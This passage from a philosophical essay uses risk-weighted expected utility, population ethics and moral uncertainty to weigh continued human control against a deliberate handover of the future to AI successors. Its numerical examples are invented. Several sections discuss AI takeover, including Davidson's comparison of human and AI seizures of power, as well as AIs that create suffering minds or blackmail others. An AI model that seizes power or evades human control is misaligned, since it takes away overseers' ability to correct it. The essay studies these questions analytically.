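A lexical view can also favour mixed worlds. Mogensen describes a version of total utilitarianism in which welfare has a higher and a lower dimension, like John Stuart Mill's higher and lower pleasures, and the higher one always takes priority. Lives rich in higher goods could then outweigh any number of lives that are slightly bad in the lower dimension. He suggests that the best human lives might outweigh any number of farmed chickens' lives in this way, if the chickens' lives are only just not worth living. The argument doesn't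 extend to torture, which would presumably count as a loss in the higher dimension too.

### Why emptiness might be worse than suffering

The empty world can rank last only if even a suffering-filled world contains something good. Achievement is one candidate, but it improves a suffering-filled world only if somebody there produces great art or science, and Pettigrew's model assumes that nobody does. A small ruling class with billions of slaves could perhaps still do excellent mathematics. But in the running example, its achievements would have to be worth as much as all the happiness in the flourishing world to lift the suffering-filled world above zero.

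The other candidate is the existence of persons, or of intelligent beings or moral agents generally. If their existence is good whatever their lives are like, every future except the empty one gains value. In the example, the empty world ranks last only if this bonus is greater than 100. With a bonus of 110, the suffering-filled world is worth 10, the modest future 150 and the flourishing future 210.

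Human control then wins by 122.1 to 75.6 at k = 2, because it has a 90% chance of avoiding the empty world and succession has only a 60% chance. It wins even under expected utility, by 141 to 126. A risk-averse agent with k = 2 would prefer human control with any bonus above about 7, which is far too small to make emptiness rank last. So a person who sees some value in the mere existence of persons has a reason to prefer human control even if they agree that a world of torment would be worse than nothing.

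But if intelligence alone makes a being's existence good, the bonus would also apply to a civilisation of machines that feel nothing, and the case for succession would regain some of its strength.

Pettigrew answers that we value human existence for what people can do with it. He adds that each of his scenarios covers the whole of history. In the miserable one, people will never make good use of their abilities, so their unfulfilled potential adds no value. If human cruelty causes the misery, the scenario may be even worse.

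This seems right about potential. It won't persuade someone who values persons for what they are rather than for what they might do, but that position has the awkward consequence that an extra chance of astronomical torment can count in favour of succession. With a bonus of 110, moving 2 percentage points of probability from the empty world to the suffering-filled one raises the value of succession from 75.6 to 75.84. Knutsson compares appeals to values that stand above individuals with accepting the death and misery of innocent people for the sake of national glory. It is hard to see why the comparison should fail just because the glory belongs to a species. So most people who judge futures by the lives in them should rank the suffering-filled world as the worst.

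### How humans could bring it about

The slave-owning oligarchy in Pettigrew's model lasts for a billion years, but a much shorter tyranny could cause astronomical suffering if its rulers could create new minds. Knutsson regards the ability to create vast numbers of beings as a basic risk factor, because without it the number of victims is limited.

Sotala and Gloor suggest that a technologically advanced society could keep criminals alive to punish them for ever, or fill its computer games with characters who can feel. Players already kill thousands of computer-controlled opponents in a single game, so the victims could easily outnumber the players. Sadism on this scale may be less unlikely than it seems, since the Romans made people fight to the death for entertainment and many people today still want criminals to suffer severely.

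People could also cause enormous suffering without wanting any. Factory farms exist because they produce meat cheaply, and people might treat digital workers much the same way. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Sotala and Gloor discuss, points out that we don't know whether happy minds are the most productive. If anxious or miserable minds worked better, competition could spread them even if most people disliked the result. Hanson expects an economy in which copies of human brains work nearly all the time but are generally happy. As Sotala and Gloor say, his forecast depends on profit and wellbeing happening to coincide.

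One reply to this pessimism, which Sotala and Gloor report, is that people are mostly lazy rather than evil, and would give up factory farming if growing meat from cells became cheaper. That is reassuring only where the cheapest method is also painless. Carl Shulman argues that some civilisations may devote resources to producing as much pleasure as possible, and others to producing pain. If both take the same resources to produce, even a slight tendency towards kindness would leave more pleasure than pain overall. But the future could still contain huge amounts of both, as in the mixed worlds discussed earlier.

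### How AI successors could bring it about

An AI system could also cause suffering without being cruel. Pain probably evolved because it is an efficient way to steer behaviour. Sotala and Gloor argue that a superintelligent AI might build robots or software agents that feel something like pain, if this were the most efficient way to make them work. Humans evolved empathy through living with one another, and an AI with no equals might have no use for it. On one psychological theory, positive emotions encourage animals to play and explore, which builds their skills and resources. An AI that needed only obedience from its workers might therefore give them fear without joy. The number of victims would depend on how simple a system can be and still suffer.

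The AI could do this because it cared only about some goal of its own, or because its designers had taught it to care only about humans. It could even be a classical utilitarian. Bostrom has estimated that each second of delay in settling space loses 10^14 potential lives, and an AI that took this literally might send out suffering robots immediately rather than spend time designing ones that didn't suffer. This should especially worry welfare-minded supporters of succession, since a utilitarian AI is close to what they hope for.

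A powerful AI might also run simulations of conscious beings to study human psychology or the evolution of life, and delete them afterwards. Or it might blackmail others by creating minds and threatening to torture them. Knutsson describes conflict between powers with advanced technology as perhaps the most prominent risk factor for astronomical suffering, and rival AI systems could fight just as rival states can. But an AI that had no rivals and cared about suffering could prevent nearly all of it, and Sotala and Gloor consider a superintelligence the most likely way to get a decision-maker with that much power. Succession might therefore carry either more of this risk than human control or much less.

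### Which option carries the greater risk

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* makes one of the few attempts to compare the two sides item by item. It uses arbitrary units, calls its figures made up, and attaches "huge error bars" to the analysis. It does not give totals.

| Source of suffering | Rogue AI | AI that follows human values |
|---|---|---|
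| Sentient parts of robots and software | −20 | −30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
| Extreme or bizarre projects | −10 | – |
| Simulations that people value for their own sake | – | −100 |
| Sadists with computing power | – | −15 |
| Wild animals, real and simulated | – | −3.2 |
| Finding ways to make the universe larger or longer-lasting | −100 | −70 |
| Unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | – | +50 |
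| Total | −210 | −228.2 |

The human side comes out slightly worse because people want to create many more conscious beings than an AI with an arbitrary goal would, and some of those beings would have horrific experiences. An AI that wanted only paperclips could leave most of its factories to simple machines. The difference between the totals is far too small to mean anything, given how the figures were produced. A risk-averse rule also depends on how likely the very worst futures are, and these figures are averages, which could come from many moderately bad futures or a few terrible ones.

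*Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025), which describes itself as a rough research note, leans towards the view that a seizure of power by AI would be less bad than one by a person or a small group. Davidson argues that evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty in humans, while developers train AI models to be honest and kind and can watch them much more closely. He thinks a human who seized power would probably be more ruthless than average, and might be vengeful or sadistic. If an AI seized power, its training to accept human control would have failed, but its training in good values might have partly worked. Even if its values were alien, it would have no reason to torture anyone out of spite.

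Davidson also sees dangers in AI takeover. We know roughly how much human values vary, and AI values could vary far more, so the systems that took power could be much worse than the average one. Future models may also get most of their training on automated tasks that reward productivity instead of kindness, and he thinks such models might waste large parts of the future. On the LessWrong forum's page for *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one commenter recalled that several people there had earlier concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation.

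Davidson compares two takeovers, which differ somewhat from the options considered here, continued human control and a deliberate handover to AI. Under continued human control, a sadist has to contend with everyone else, so the risk should be lower than under a dictator. In a deliberate handover, people could choose which AI systems to trust instead of being left with whichever ones had broken free.

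Still, he may be right that AI systems with strange values are more likely to waste the future and humans are more likely to fill it with deliberate cruelty. The choice would then depend on which outcome is worse. If human control carries a 2% chance of suffering and succession carries none, succession scores 36 and human control 29.04 when suffering ranks last. Adding the bonus of 110 for the existence of persons puts emptiness last, and with the same probabilities human control then scores about 122 and succession about 76.

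The risk under succession also depends on how close the AI comes to sharing human values. A system whose only goal was to make paperclips would have no particular reason to create anything like a human being. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay suggests the most dangerous systems may be those whose goals are nearly right. For instance, an AI meant to create vast numbers of happy simulated people might save computing power by simulating them badly, leaving them with mental disorders or in surroundings that drove them mad. Humans would probably notice and correct the mistake if they were still in control, but after a full handover they might have no way to do so.

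## Where zero sits, and when a modest future ranks below an empty one

The value of zero we have given the empty world so far is arbitrary. If we gave it 100 or −7 instead and moved every other future by the same amount, risk-weighted expected utility (REU) would give the same verdicts. The substantial claim is that the modest future is better than the empty world by a certain amount. If it is only slightly better, REU favours human control only under a very steep risk function. If the modest future is worse than the empty one, REU cannot favour human control under any risk function in the running example.

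### Labels and distances

If we add 100 to every value in the version of the example where neither option can lead to a suffering-filled world, the empty world is worth 100, the modest future 140 and the flourishing future 200. At k = 2, human control then scores 133 and succession 136, up from 33 and 36. Both scores rise by 100 because the calculation starts from the value of the worst outcome, which has risen by 100, and every later term depends on the difference between two neighbouring outcomes, which stays the same.

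Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, gives the general result that replacing every utility u with a × u + b, where a is positive, changes the REU of every gamble in the same way. The ranking of gambles therefore stays the same.

Utility scales are like temperature scales. Water freezes at 0 in Celsius and 32 in Fahrenheit, but the relative sizes of temperature intervals are the same on both. Buchak notes in *Risk and Tradeoffs* that only what all equivalent utility scales share, such as the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes, is a fact about the agent's utilities. In the running example, the modest future lies 40% of the way from the empty world to the flourishing one on all of these scales.

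The added constant has to be known and the same in every future. The bonus of 110 for the existence of persons changed the verdict because every future except the empty one received it.

### How good the modest future has to be

Keep the empty world at 0 and the flourishing future at 100, and call the value of the modest future m. As long as m is between them, human control scores r(0.9) × m + r(0.1) × (100 − m) and succession scores r(0.6) × 100. The two are equal when

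m = 100 × (r(0.6) − r(0.1)) / (r(0.9) − r(0.1))

| Steepness k | Break-even value of the modest future | Better option if the modest future is worth 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5 | AI succession |
| 2 | 43.75 | AI succession |
| 2.585 | about 34.8 | Human control |

The last value of k represents roughly the most cautious attitude that Buchak considers reasonable. An expected utility maximiser will choose human control only if the modest future is nearly two thirds as good as the flourishing one. For an agent with k = 2, the threshold is less than half, and the 40 in the example falls just below it.

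The break-even value keeps falling as k rises, but it never reaches zero. So if the modest future is better than an empty one, some risk function will favour human control, though it may be implausibly steep. With a modest future worth 1, k would have to be above 11.

Now suppose the modest future is worth −10. Human control has an 80% chance of leading to it, and so only a 20% chance of a future at least as good as the empty one. Succession is certain to lead to a future at least that good, and its chance of a flourishing future is 60%, compared with 10% under human control. Succession therefore stochastically dominates human control, so every strictly increasing risk function ranks succession higher. At k = 1 succession is worth 60 and human control 2, and at k = 2 they are worth 36 and −8.6. Succession's lead stays above 10, the difference between the two options' worst outcomes, however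 high k is.

The scores don't jump as m passes zero, because the modest and empty worlds are equally good at that point and it doesn't matter which ranks last. But the weights do. At k = 2, when the modest future drops below the empty world, its weight under human control rises from 0.80 to 0.96, while the empty world's weight falls from 0.19 to 0.03. The agent's caution, which was directed mostly at the chance that nobody would exist, shifts to the future that human control will probably produce. Anyone who defends human control on grounds of caution therefore has to believe that a mediocre human future is better than none, which no theory of risk can establish.

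### Theories that move the modest future

Under total utilitarianism, the modest future beats the empty world if the good in its lives outweighs the bad, counting animals' lives as well as people's. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, think the suffering that animal farming causes may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over the last few centuries. If people kept such farms indefinitely, a future in which they were fairly happy could still rank below the empty world.

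Even without the farms, total utilitarianism can weaken the case for human control, because a modest future may be worth very little compared with a flourishing one. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that a civilisation that never left our solar system might achieve less than a billionth of the value of one that filled a galaxy with good lives. If the flourishing future is a billion times as good as the modest one, m is 0.0000001 rather than 40, and only an agent with k above about 51 would choose human control.

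An upper limit on value would have the opposite effect. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) considers a version of utilitarianism in which more welfare is always better but value levels off below a ceiling. One of its examples is a "common-sense utopia", with a hundred billion free and wonderfully happy people alive at any time. Intuitively, we should not give up this utopia for a 0.1% chance of a better future and a 99.9% risk of painless extinction, however good the better future would be. If the ceiling is low enough to put even the modest future at 90, human control wins by 82 to 60 under expected utility, without any risk aversion.

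Critical-level views subtract a fixed amount c from each person's lifetime welfare before adding up, so a life improves the world only if its welfare is above c. One motive is to avoid what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that for any population with excellent lives, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living is better. The usual version of total utilitarianism implies this conclusion. If c is positive, lives barely worth living make the world worse.

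In the running example, suppose average welfare is 10 in the modest future and 100 in the flourishing one (both figures are invented). A critical level of 5 then removes half of the modest future's value but only a twentieth of the flourishing future's.

| Critical level | Modest future | Flourishing future | Better option at k = 1 | Better option at k = 2 | Better option at k = 2.585 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
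| −10 | 80 | 110 | Human control | Human control | Human control |
| 0 | 40 | 100 | AI succession | AI succession | Human control |
| 5 | 20 | 95 | AI succession | AI succession | AI succession |
| 12.5 | −10 | 87.5 | AI succession | AI succession | AI succession |

At a critical level of 12.5, the modest future ranks below the empty world even if everyone in it has a life worth living. Succession then dominates, as before.

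Mogensen knows of no plausible theory of this additive kind with a negative critical level, but average utilitarianism can behave as if it had one. If a very large population exists whatever we do, an extra life raises the average whenever it is better than that population's average. Most creatures that have lived on Earth were wild animals, and their lives may have been bad on balance. Adding even a rather bad life would then raise the average, and the modest future would move closer to the flourishing one, as in the first row of the table. For this to happen, the existing population must be large compared with the future one, which would probably require a lot of life on other planets. Parfit also pointed out an ugly consequence of average utilitarianism, which is that people living in hell would make the world better by having children who suffered only slightly less than they did.

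Few people are certain of any of these theories. Mogensen describes a common proposal to weight each theory's valuation by one's confidence in it. Someone who gives equal credence to total utilitarianism and to a critical level of 12.5 will behave roughly as if the level were 6.25. The modest future is then worth 15 and the flourishing one 93.75, so succession wins at all three values of k. As long as the only candidate levels are zero and positive ones, moral uncertainty lowers the modest future's value below what total utilitarianism assigns it.

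But critical levels can also count heavily against succession. In Hanson's economy of copied human minds, "spurs", copies that exist for minutes or hours to do one task, would do most of the work. Mogensen thinks a spur's lifetime welfare, however pleasant its short life, would fall below any critical level high enough to avoid the repugnant conclusion, which would make Hanson's future a moral catastrophe. Moorhouse and MacAskill also note that a future of happy but very short-lived digital beings might have negative value on such a view. If succession's 60% chance of flourishing were really a chance of such a future, and human lives stayed above the critical level, succession could lead to nothing better than an empty world, so human control would dominate.

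A lower critical level for beings like these would avoid that result. Blackorby and colleagues, whose proposal Mogensen discusses, would set the level by species and lower it for creatures whose lives are less unified over time. Mogensen objects that this brings back the repugnant conclusion in another form, because if ants have a critical level of zero, a large enough number of barely happy ants is better than any human population.

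### Worlds without an order

According to the procreation asymmetry, extra happy lives make the world neither better nor worse. One could represent this, perhaps too simply, by assigning a value of zero to every future that contains only happy lives. The empty, modest and flourishing worlds would then be equally good, and the choice would depend entirely on the risk of bad lives.

The philosopher John Broome showed that adding a person can't leave a world exactly as good as it was across a range of welfare levels. Suppose a world contains one person, whose welfare is 5, and adding a second person would leave it exactly as good whether that person's welfare was 5 or 6. The two larger worlds would then have to be equally good. But they contain the same people, and one of them is better off in the second world, so the second should be better. Defenders of the asymmetry therefore tend to leave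 such worlds unranked against the original.

Adding happy lives can then cancel out other improvements. Suppose the same person's welfare rises from 5 to 6 and a second person is added at 1. A world where both are at 5 seems better than this one, because it has more total welfare, equally distributed. But by the asymmetry, that equal world is not better than the original. The world with 6 and 1 therefore cannot be better than the original either, even though the original person is better off. Mogensen infers that it may be hard for anyone who accepts the asymmetry to argue that human survival would be better than extinction, whatever other values they appeal to. A modest future might contain great art and fulfil the hopes of people alive today, and still not rank above an empty world.

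A less sweeping view limits neutrality to a range of welfare levels. Adding lives above the range makes the world better, adding lives below it makes the world worse, and adding lives within it does neither. One version of this view treats every level in the range as an acceptable critical level, and ranks one world above another only if it is better at all of them. With a range from 0 to 12.5, the modest future in the example is worth between 40 and −10, depending on the critical level. It is therefore neither better nor worse than the empty world, though the flourishing future is better than both.

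REU requires a single value for each outcome, which isn't available here. We could extend it by running the calculation at every level in the range and accepting only verdicts that hold at all of them. At k = 2, succession ranks higher at every level, so the missing ranking doesn't affect the choice. At k = 2.585, human control ranks higher at a level of 0 and succession ranks higher at 5, so the extended rule gives no verdict for an agent this cautious.

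### Extinction as the zero point

Recent work on the long-term future often gives near-term extinction a value of zero. Moorhouse and MacAskill define amounts of value using gambles that risk extinction. They use "eutopia" for a future at least 90% as good as the best one humanity could feasibly reach. Eutopia is more than twice as good as another future if a 50–50 gamble between eutopia and near-term extinction is better than getting that other future for certain. They conclude that we should probably prefer a 60–40 gamble between eutopia and extinction to many futures that seem wonderful. Succession has the same odds in the running example.

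Values measured this way suit an expected utility maximiser, but a risk-averse rule needs values that don't already include an attitude to risk. Suppose an agent with k = 2 values a modest future at 40. The agent would swap it for a gamble only if the chance of flourishing were above about 63%, since 0.63² is roughly 0.4, so the definition above would put the modest future at 63. If we then use 63 in the REU formula with k = 2, we count the agent's caution twice, and human control seems to win by about 51 to 36. With the modest future at 40, the same agent prefers succession by 36 to 33.

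The convention can also include a view about population ethics. Forethought's formula for total welfare assigns a wellbeing of 0 to anyone who doesn't exist in an outcome. Like total utilitarianism, this treats non-existence as equal in value to a life that is neither good nor bad. A defender of critical levels would equate it with a life at the critical level, c. The two sides could both assign extinction a value of zero and still disagree about whether the modest future ranks above it.

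Even extinction has a value of exactly zero only under a precise description, since a violent end would involve suffering and a very slow one might allow many more good lives. Pettigrew's model, for instance, gives extinction a small positive value.

Describing other futures as "near zero" is riskier. Forethought includes in this group a future in which a misaligned superintelligence disempowers humanity but conserves us as we have conserved giant pandas. Such a world may well be worth almost nothing compared with the best possible future, but a contributor to the *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against treating futures with a tiny fraction of the best attainable value as barren or neutral. They could still be far better than the world today, and all the joy and freedom in them would be real. Dominance arguments also depend on whether a future is slightly better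 or slightly worse than an empty world, and rounding its value to zero removes that information.

### Rules for which zero does matter

Some rank-dependent rules depend on where zero is set. The best known is cumulative prospect theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992 to describe how people choose. It divides outcomes into gains and losses relative to a reference point, usually what the person has now. The weight of a gain depends on the probability of doing at least that well, and the weight of a loss depends on the probability of doing at least that badly.

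Some evidence supports this division. The economist Matthew Rabin, whom Buchak discusses, considered people who would, at any level of wealth, refuse a fair coin-flip between losing $100 and winning $110. Expected utility theory implies that they would also refuse a coin-flip between losing $1,000 and winning any sum at all, which hardly anyone would do. Rabin suspected that part of the explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain.

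Suppose that only succession carries the 2% chance of a suffering-filled world, and that we square the probabilities of both gains and losses. If the empty world is set at zero, suffering is a loss of 100 with a probability of 2%, which subtracts only 0.02² × 100 = 0.04 from succession's score. Its 60% chance of flourishing adds 36, as before, so succession scores 35.96 and human control scores 33.

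If we set the suffering-filled world to zero instead, no outcome counts as a loss. Succession has a 98% chance of the first gain of 100 and a 60% chance of a second. Squaring those probabilities gives it a score of 96.04 + 36 = 132.04, so human control ranks higher with 133. The same 2% risk now lowers succession's score by 3.96, 99 times as much as before.

| World with a value of zero | Human control | AI succession | Lead under this rule | Lead under REU at k = 2 |
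|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffering-filled | 133 | 132.04 | Human control by 0.96 | Human control by 0.96 |
| Empty | 33 | 35.96 | Succession by 2.96 | Human control by 0.96 |
| Modest | 0.2 | 15.16 | Succession by 14.96 | Human control by 0.96 |

The last row treats the modest future as the status quo, which is perhaps closest to how people think, so the empty world counts as a loss. Succession's 40% chance of an outcome at least that bad gets a weight of only 0.16, so the rule makes the agent risk-averse about gains but risk-seeking about losses. REU avoids this because it in effect gives a loss of probability q a weight of 1 − r(1 − q). With that weight on losses, cumulative prospect theory would give the same verdict wherever we put zero.

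Squaring both sides is a simplification. Tversky and Kahneman's own weighting function exaggerates small probabilities, and they also multiply losses by a factor they estimated at about 2.25. With the empty world at zero, that factor would have to be above 75 to make human control win by itself. Exaggerating the small probability could do so more easily. If the weights for gains stay the same, human control wins once the 2% chance of suffering has a weight above 0.03.

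People's choices change with the reference point, so a theory of how people behave can reasonably depend on it too. That dependence is harder to accept in a rule for deciding who should control the future. For a gambler, the status quo is a natural reference point, but it is less clear what the status quo would be for the whole future. It could mean that the world stays as it is now, or that it continues along its present path, which might lead to any of the four futures.

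Zero can also matter under expected utility if utility is not proportional to value. Mogensen considers an S-shaped utility function, bounded above and below, with its inflection point at a world that contains nothing of value. An agent with this function is risk-averse among worlds better than that one and risk-seeking among worse ones. Because the function applies to the whole universe, the agent's attitude to a gamble on Earth's future could depend on whether creatures on distant planets have good lives.

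## How to enter an AI-populated world whose value is unknown

The running example gives succession a 60% chance of a flourishing future and a 40% chance of an empty one. Both futures could be galaxies of busy machines that look the same to an outside observer and differ only in whether the machines feel anything. Someone who expects succession to produce such a galaxy, but doesn't know which kind, still has to decide how to enter it into the calculation.

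An analyst could enter an AI-populated world of unknown value as a single outcome at its average value, 0.6 × 100 = 60. A second option is to split it into the two worlds it might turn out to be, one worth 100 with probability 0.6 and one worth 0 with probability 0.4. A third is to rank it at the bottom, here level with the empty world, because nobody can evaluate it.

| Treatment of the AI-populated world | Succession at k = 1 | Succession at k = 2 | Succession at k = 2.585 |
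|---|---|---|---|
| One outcome at its average value | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Split into flourishing and empty | 60 | 36 | about 26.7 |
| At the bottom by decree | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Human control, for comparison | 42 | 33 | about 30.6 |

Expected utility gives succession the same score whether the AI-populated world's possible values are averaged into one outcome or split into separate ones, but risk-weighted expected utility (REU) does not. Under REU at k = 2.585, human control beats succession by about 4 points when the values are split and loses by about 29 when they are averaged.

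### Why an average hides the risk

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* states that the utility of any state of affairs equals the average utility of the ways it could turn out, each weighted by its probability given that state of affairs. Under expected utility, it therefore makes no difference whether we average over the two kinds of AI-populated world beforehand or in the final calculation.

If an agent enters the AI-populated world as a single outcome worth its average of 60, REU has no improvements for r to weight, so the agent treats succession as a guaranteed future worth 60. But neither of the worlds that succession might produce is worth 60. Mogensen suggests that continued human existence may seem a safer bet than AI because human values are much easier to predict. Using the average prevents the agent from taking that difference in predictability into account.

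The caution here, like Sheila the birdwatcher's, concerns the gamble as a whole. Buchak distinguishes this from caution based on the value of particular outcomes. When we replace a gamble with its average, we treat its spread as a feature of a single outcome, and this reason for caution disappears.

Each outcome therefore has to specify everything the chooser cares about. *Localism in decision theory* contrasts a view on which outcomes may include only features such as money, status or wellbeing with a broader view on which they must include everything the agent cares about. This dispute among decision theorists hardly matters here, because the chooser cares about wellbeing and both views allow it. "AI systems run the galaxy" is too coarse a description on either view, because it doesn't specify whether anyone's life goes well.

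Giving the AI-populated world a single, more cautious value doesn't reliably replace splitting it, because the right value depends on how likely succession is to lead there. At k = 2 the split gamble scores 36, so entering 36 works if succession is certain to lead to the AI-populated world. Suppose instead that it has a 50% chance of leading there and otherwise leads to a modest future, worth 40. Splitting then gives a 20% chance of 0, a 50% chance of 40 and a 30% chance of 100, for a score of 0.8² × 40 + 0.3² × 60 = 31. With the AI-populated world entered at 36, the score would be 36 + 0.5² × 4 = 37. To get 31 we would have to enter 28, which we could only find by doing the split calculation first.

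Splitting a future more finely than necessary does not change the score. If we divide the flourishing future into two equally good ones with a 30% chance each, we only add a step of size zero. Splitting too little, however, can change the verdict. The value of 100 for a flourishing future might itself be an average, for instance of worlds worth 150 and 50 with equal probability. Succession would then score 0.6² × 50 + 0.3² × 100 = 27 at k = 2, below the 33 for human control, though its expected utility would still be 60.

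We also have to treat both options alike, because averaging an option's possible futures removes its penalty for risk. At k = 2, if we split human control into its possible futures but average those of succession, succession wins by 60 to 33. If we do the reverse, human control wins by 42 to 36.

Ranking the AI-populated world last by decree errs in the other direction. The decree resembles maximin, which chooses the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, calls maximin an extreme form of risk aversion and for that reason doubts that many people would adopt it. But even under maximin the two options would tie here, because human control can also end in an empty world. Accepting the decree means assuming the worst only about AI systems. It also makes evidence useless, since succession would still score 0 if we became 99% confident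 that the machines had wonderful lives.

### How confident one has to be that the successors are conscious

Now suppose succession is certain to produce an AI-populated world, worth 100 if its minds are conscious and 0 if they are not. If c is the chooser's credence that they are conscious, succession scores r(c) × 100. It matches human control when

c^k = (score of human control) / 100

| Steepness k | Required credence if conscious minds are sure to have good lives | Required credence if they have an 80% chance of good lives |
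|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 52.5% |
| 2 | about 57% | about 72% |
| 2.585 | about 63% | about 79% |

The last column assumes that the world is worth nothing if the minds are conscious but their lives don't go well. If they might also suffer, the required credence would be even higher. All these thresholds are illustrative and depend on the invented values for human control.

The 60% credence in the running example is enough at k = 2 but not at k = 2.585. But if conscious minds are sure to have good lives, even an extremely cautious agent never needs a credence above 90%. At 90%, succession is as likely as human control to avoid an empty world and far more likely to lead to a flourishing one, so it stochastically dominates human control.

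Philosophers who write about the treatment of AI systems often use a much lower standard. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, assume that a system merits moral consideration if, on our evidence, there is a non-negligible probability that it has interests that matter in their own right. If, for example, 5% is non-negligible, it could be wrong to delete or deceive a system with a 5% chance of being conscious. But a succession with a 5% chance of producing conscious minds scores 5 under expected utility and 0.25 at k = 2. One can therefore consistently think that we should be kind to AI systems but shouldn't hand the future to them.

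The choice about AI succession depends on whether the minds that eventually fill the future are sentient, and surveys usually don't measure beliefs about that. Bradley and Saad cite a 2024 survey by Anthis and colleagues in which younger people tended to think it more likely that sentient AI will exist within 100 years. One sentient system in a laboratory would make that forecast true, but the minds that fill the future might have a completely different design.

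For the same reason, a credence about present systems doesn't carry over directly to AI successors. These might descend from today's language models, or they might be whole-brain emulations, computer systems that copy the causal structure of a brain. In a story by Bradley and Saad, a company builds an emulation called Emma from brain scans of thousands of volunteers. At first it isn't clear whether she can be conscious, but experts' doubts fade as such emulations come to resemble normal human brains more closely. That kind of evidence wouldn't help with a system whose workings are nothing like a brain's.

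A chooser therefore has to combine several judgements. Suppose they think there is a 30% chance that the successors will be emulations, which they are 90% sure would be conscious, and a 70% chance of something else, for which they put the figure at 30%. Their overall credence is 0.27 + 0.21 = 48%. This would be enough for succession under expected utility but not at k = 2. (These numbers, too, are invented.)

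The relevant credence is about the consciousness of everyone who would live in an AI-run future, not just the AI systems running it. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) notes that non-sentient AI systems could take over, with humanity extinct, and still create many other beings with very good lives.

### When the doubt is about values

Someone could know everything about AI successors' inner lives and still not know how much a world full of them would be worth. Van de Poel (2025) separates descriptive uncertainty from moral uncertainty in decisions about risk. A government faces descriptive uncertainty when it doesn't know how a policy will affect the economy and people's mental health. It faces moral uncertainty when it doesn't know whether to aim at the greatest good or give priority to individual rights. For AI successors, the descriptive questions include whether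 they are conscious and whether they fare well. The moral questions include whether their welfare counts equally and whether it matters that they aren't human.

Even assigning zero to a world without consciousness depends on a moral view. Many philosophers think that only beings capable of pleasant or unpleasant experiences have moral status. But Mogensen reports that some think consciousness without such feelings may be enough, and others think preferences may be enough without consciousness. Philosophers also disagree about whether some beings' welfare counts for more than others'. If AI welfare counted half as much as human welfare, a flourishing AI world would be worth 50, and the required credence in consciousness would be between 81% and 84% at all three values of k.

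The choice between succession and human control can depend on whether the risk function r applies to moral uncertainty as well as factual uncertainty. Suppose a chooser is 80% confident that the successors would be conscious and have good lives, and 75% confident that such lives would matter as much as human ones rather than not at all. The chance that the world is worth 100 is then 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%, as in the running example. If we apply r to both doubts, succession scores about 26.7 at k = 2.585 and loses to human control. If we average over the moral views first and apply r only to the facts, the good world is worth 75, and succession scores about 42.1 and beats human control.

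*Rationality and Moral Risk*, a dissertation, defends moral hedging. The most popular form of hedging weights each theory's valuation by one's confidence in it, which makes it risk-neutral between theories. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) describe the analogy behind this method in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*. We decide whether to pack waterproofs without knowing if it will rain, and we decide whether to eat meat without knowing if that is permissible. If the two cases are alike, it seems someone who is risk-averse about facts should also be risk-averse about values.

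I think the best reason to accept this is that otherwise the score depends on whether we classify a doubt as factual or moral. Imagine one person who is 60% sure that the successors are conscious, and another who is certain that they aren't but is 60% sure that their preferences matter anyway. Both think there is a 60% chance that the world is worth 100. If r covers only factual doubts, then at k = 2 the first person scores succession at 36 and the second scores it at 60. It is hard to see why the second person should be so much bolder. *What to do when a transformative experience might change your attitudes to risk* (2023) takes a similar approach to a personal version of the problem. People who don't know how much they would value being a parent until they become one can include that uncertainty in the decision along with everything else.

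Recklessness is another reason. Zhao quotes the philosopher Rosenthal, who compares an act that may be extremely choiceworthy or morally horrific with one that may be mildly good or mildly bad. Averaging could rate them about equally, but Rosenthal thinks risking the moral catastrophe will sometimes be too reckless. Handing the future to beings whose lives might not matter seems to carry that sort of risk.

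Zhao argues that nearly everyone should maximise expected moral value when the uncertainty is about facts, because most risks even out over a long series of decisions. In one of his examples, a risky treatment has a 50% chance of saving 1,000 people and a 50% chance of saving nobody, while a safe one saves 400. Across 100 independent repetitions, the risky treatment has about a 97% chance of saving more people than the safe one. But moral doubts don't even out like this, because if the welfare of AI systems doesn't matter, it doesn't matter in any of the decisions that depend on it.

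Some philosophers reject the analogy between moral and factual uncertainty. They think that what we should do depends on our evidence about the facts but not on our confidence in moral theories. If AI welfare counts equally, we should count it equally, however unsure we are that it does. The risk function would then not apply to moral doubts, but a chooser who has such doubts would get no guidance about them.

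A more technical objection is that amounts of value may not be meaningfully comparable across moral theories. *Against Moral Hedging* (2015) gives a counterexample to a family of rules for moral uncertainty and suggests that they fail because they assume such comparisons are possible. REU needs even more of these comparisons than averaging does, because it must rank every outcome under every theory in a single order.

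Suppose the successors are certain to be conscious and have good lives, and the chooser is 60% confident that those lives count fully and 40% confident that they don't count at all. At k = 2, succession scores 36 and human control 33. Now suppose every future, including the empty one, is worth 100 more, but only under the theory that counts AI lives. That theory's recommendations don't change, and under expected utility succession still leads by 18. But at k = 2, succession now scores 72 and human control about 73.3, so human control leads. A risk-averse chooser therefore needs to know how well off the world is under one theory compared with another, and neither theory includes that comparison.

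In *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, Makins proposes a way around such comparisons. We ask how much the chooser would desire an option, supposing that a given theory is true, rather than how much value the theory assigns to it. The answers then all concern one person's desires, which could in principle lie on a single scale. But the resulting scores depend partly on the chooser, so two people with the same credences in the same theories could reach different verdicts.

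Risk aversion also does little to limit the influence of extreme theories. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, points out that any theory has "amplifications", which have the same verdicts and explanations but much higher stakes, and that we can't rule them all out. Unless r reduces small probabilities to zero, a theory with high enough stakes will still dominate the calculation. If r does reduce them to zero, the rule values a near-certain penny with a tiny chance of doom the same as a guaranteed penny.

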